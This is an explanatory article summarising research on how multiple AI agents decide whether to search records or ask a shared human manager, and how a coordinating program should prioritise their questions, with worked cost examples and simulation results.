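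The problem first arose with operators who supervise several robots. *Plan or not* (2014) estimated that one person could handle 2.30 robots at once if the robots could plan for themselves and 1.66 if they couldn't. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) divided an operator's attention by giving each robot a score. People who use software agents now face the same problem. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, run three or more agents simultaneously at least once a week. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who often work this way, typically with three agents. The developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed their input.

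### Searching, working or asking

An agent that lacks a fact may be able to find it without asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled the choice between asking and searching for several agents at once. In their running example, a manager has given each agent one purchase to arrange but left out one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Records of earlier orders may contain the requirement, or only the manager may know it. To finish, an agent must obtain it and complete any work that doesn't depend on it, such as calculating what each supplier would charge.

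Time passes in periods, and a central program makes all the decisions:

1. The program decides whether to send the manager a new question.
2. The manager is available with probability a. If available, they answer at most one waiting question, which the program selects.
3. Each agent searches the records once, does one unit of work, or waits.

An agent can keep working or searching after it has asked. If a search succeeds before the manager answers, the program withdraws the question.

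The program tries to keep the total of four costs as low as possible:

- w for each period in which a task is unfinished, with a higher w for more urgent tasks
- c for each search
- κ for sending a question, which interrupts the manager
- η for each answer, which takes the manager's time.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the requirement at all. Let p be the probability that they do, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

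q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, and further failures lower it to 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%.

### When one agent should ask

An agent that has finished its other work can only search, ask or wait. Wang and colleagues proved that it needs only two thresholds, each a number of failed searches. The first determines when it should ask, and the second determines when it should stop searching while it waits for an answer.

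While a question is waiting and the manager is away, another search is worthwhile if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

A successful search saves the agent the cost of an answer, η, and an average wait of 1/a periods. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the saving is 3 units, so the agent should search as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%. In this example, it gives up after five failures.

The other threshold depends on κ, the cost of interrupting the manager. If κ is 1.5, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If κ is 8, it should ask after three failures. If κ is 60, it should ask only after six. That is one more failure than it would tolerate with a question already waiting, because a successful search would still avoid the 60-unit cost of interrupting.

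Having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask early. The table gives the average total cost of three plans when w = κ = η = 1, c = 0.1, a = 0.5 and p = 0.5, and a single search settles whether the records contain the requirement.

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the manager is away | Ask first, never search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 | 4.00 |
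| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 | 4.00 |

An agent with no other work should search first, but one with a unit of work left should ask first. If it searches first and succeeds, which happens half the time, it needs another period for the work, adding 0.5 periods on average. If it asks first and the manager is available, it does the work while the manager answers. It needs the extra period only if the manager is away and the search succeeds, which adds 0.25 periods on average.

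The table also shows the benefit of letting the program withdraw a question. Without withdrawal, an agent that asks must give up its search, so the best plan for an agent with one unit of work is to search first, at a cost of 3.60. With withdrawal, it can ask first, at a cost of 3.55. The saving is small, and the manager has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%, but the task finishes sooner. A system that asks more questions may therefore be making better use of the manager.

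These effects occur across a range of settings. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings tested. Withdrawal always lowered the cost, and in 19% to 40% of settings it also raised the number of answers.

Under the model's assumptions, work done before the answer arrives is never wasted. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found that whether this holds depends on what information the agent lacks. When agents lacked information about the goal, an answer lost nearly all its value once they were 10% of the way through a task. Information about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that asked for clarification after the midpoint did worse than if they had never asked. An agent that is unsure of its goal therefore has a further reason to ask early, and may have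 little work it can safely do while it waits.

### Which question to answer first

A simple way to share the manager would be to give each waiting question a score based on its own task, such as its urgency, and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues proved that no score of this kind is always optimal, using three purchases:

- A is urgent (w = 4), and the records probably contain the requirement (p = 0.75).
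- B is less urgent (w = 1), and the records probably don't contain it (p = 0.10).
- C is the least urgent (w = 0.5), and only the manager knows the requirement (p = 0).

The manager is always available, the agents have no other work, and one search is enough to find out whether the records contain the requirement. A search costs 0.01. Sending a question costs 0.05, and so does answering one.

Suppose only A and B are waiting. While the manager answers one agent, the other searches, and the first period costs 5.11 in total whichever agent goes first. If the manager answers A first, B still needs an answer with probability 0.9, at a cost of 1.1, so the expected further cost is 0.99. If the manager answers B first, A still needs an answer with probability 0.25, at a cost of 4.1, so the expected further cost is 1.025. The manager should therefore answer A first.

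With C added, the manager does better to answer B first instead of A. The first period now costs 5.61. If the manager answers A first, B and C will probably both still need answers, and the later periods cost 2.04 on average. If the manager answers B first, A will probably find its requirement in the records, leaving the manager free to answer C, and the later periods cost 1.75 on average.

| Waiting | Total cost, A first | Total cost, B first |
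|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

Nothing about A or B has changed, so their scores would be the same in both cases. But B should rank above A only when C is waiting, so either ranking would be wrong in one case.

Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of sets and changed the best decision in 0.8%. So a good score can still work well in practice.

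### A price for each pair of tasks

Calculating the best plan exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. Their *pairwise coordination policy* works as follows:

1. For each task, it calculates the lowest expected cost if that task had the manager to itself.
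2. For each pair, it calculates the lowest expected cost if the two shared the manager. The difference between this and the sum of their separate costs is the pair's *price of shared attention*.
3. It estimates the future cost of any situation by adding up the separate costs and all the prices.
4. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost, then repeats the process with what it has learned.

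If each of the four stuck agents had the person to itself, their waits would add up to eight minutes. In each pair, the agent answered second waits an extra two minutes while the person answers the other. The six pairs add 12 minutes, which gives the correct total of 20.

The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their requirement. Once no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum. No such general guarantee exists while searches may still succeed, although a designer can check small cases individually.

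Prices calculated for pairs of agents may not reflect a bottleneck that arises only in a larger group. Suppose 12 equally urgent tasks each have nine periods of work left, and the manager is always available. Any two agents can get their answers before they finish working, so every price is zero at first, and answering now looks no better than answering later. The standard policy answers a question whenever there is such a tie, which is optimal here and costs 114 units. A version that waits instead costs 163.

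The team tested the policy on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the optimum.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Largest cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same method without the prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
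| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

Most of the saving over the three simple rules comes from choosing well between searching, working and asking for each task, since the method without prices does almost as well on average. The prices help more as the number of tasks grows. In a separate set of simulations, they saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

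### Tests with language-model agents

In a case study, Wang and colleagues had agents running on GPT-6.1-Sol handle four purchases at a time. Each agent had to find the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within an unstated time limit. A search returned six documents, including outdated and draft requirements, but the valid requirements were among them only if the search succeeded. A script played the manager and always answered correctly.

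The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies in one. The prices made the most difference when the manager was available only a quarter of the time and each search cost 1.5 units. A search had a 24% chance of success and would save the agent at most 4.6 units, or 1.1 on average. This was less than the search cost, so the policy without prices never searched. But a success also shortened the queue for the other agents. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches on average and asked three questions instead of four, which cut the cost by 11.2%. Luck had a large effect on this figure because there were only ten sets of purchases per setting, but the expected saving under the model was similar, at 9.4%.

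The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 unsuccessful ones. The case study therefore tests the coordination but provides little evidence about agents that misread their records.

A language model can also act as the coordinator, without an explicit calculation. In Chen and Chen's *JarvisBench* (2026), one model watches the agents and decides when to consult the user, who is played by another language model. On projects with two or three agents, this raised scores by 12.5 to 28.2 points out of 100, with at most one question per project on average. Without the coordinator, the agents couldn't reach the user after the first request, so the experiment doesn't show whether a coordinator does better than agents that ask for themselves.

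Long and colleagues let the person decide which agent to attend to. They gave 16 developers a planning tool, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moments. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment tested all three tools together, so the dashboard may account for only part of the gain.

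### Unknown probabilities and wrong answers

The pairwise policy needs estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. Wang and colleagues tested it with wrong estimates on 144 sets of four tasks. Its average excess over the optimal cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but its largest excess rose from 1.76% to 10.26%. The worst results came from underestimating the person's availability by 0.2. In that case the method without prices did better, probably because the prices had become too high. For two equally urgent tasks with no other work, the price is w/a, where a is the person's availability, so estimating a as 0.3 instead of 0.5 raises the price by two-thirds.

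A system could learn the probabilities as it goes, but it learns only from the questions it asks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the query to an expert with a queue. The system finds out whether the model was right only after the expert replies. If a few lucky results make the model look reliable, the system may stop consulting the expert and never discover its mistake. The proposed method therefore assumes the lowest model accuracy that is plausible given the evidence so far, which leads it to ask more at first. It also accounts for the queue, since the best policy consults the expert less often as the queue grows.

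Learning was worthwhile when the model's confidence was misleading. On a set of medical questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its attempts agreed. Saketos and colleagues measured each policy's loss relative to a policy that was given the true accuracies. On the medical questions, a policy that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right lost 20 to 65 times as much as the best learning method. That policy did much better on two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy.

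In both models, the person is always right. If the person who answers the four stuck agents is instead wrong 10% of the time, and the agents notice at once and ask again, the total wait rises from 20 minutes to about 22. An agent that notices only after acting on the answer also has to redo the work.

Errors may also become more common as one person supervises more agents. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers and linked mental fatigue from using AI to more mistakes. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the workers most at risk used several AI tools or oversaw several agents. A survey can't show that the agents caused the fatigue. If they did, each question would make the answers to other agents less reliable as well as delaying them, but the pairwise prices include only the delay.

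A search can also turn up wrong information, such as an outdated requirement. If the agent then withdraws its question, the person loses the chance to correct the error. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the agent may do better to leave its question in the queue and ask the person to confirm what it found.
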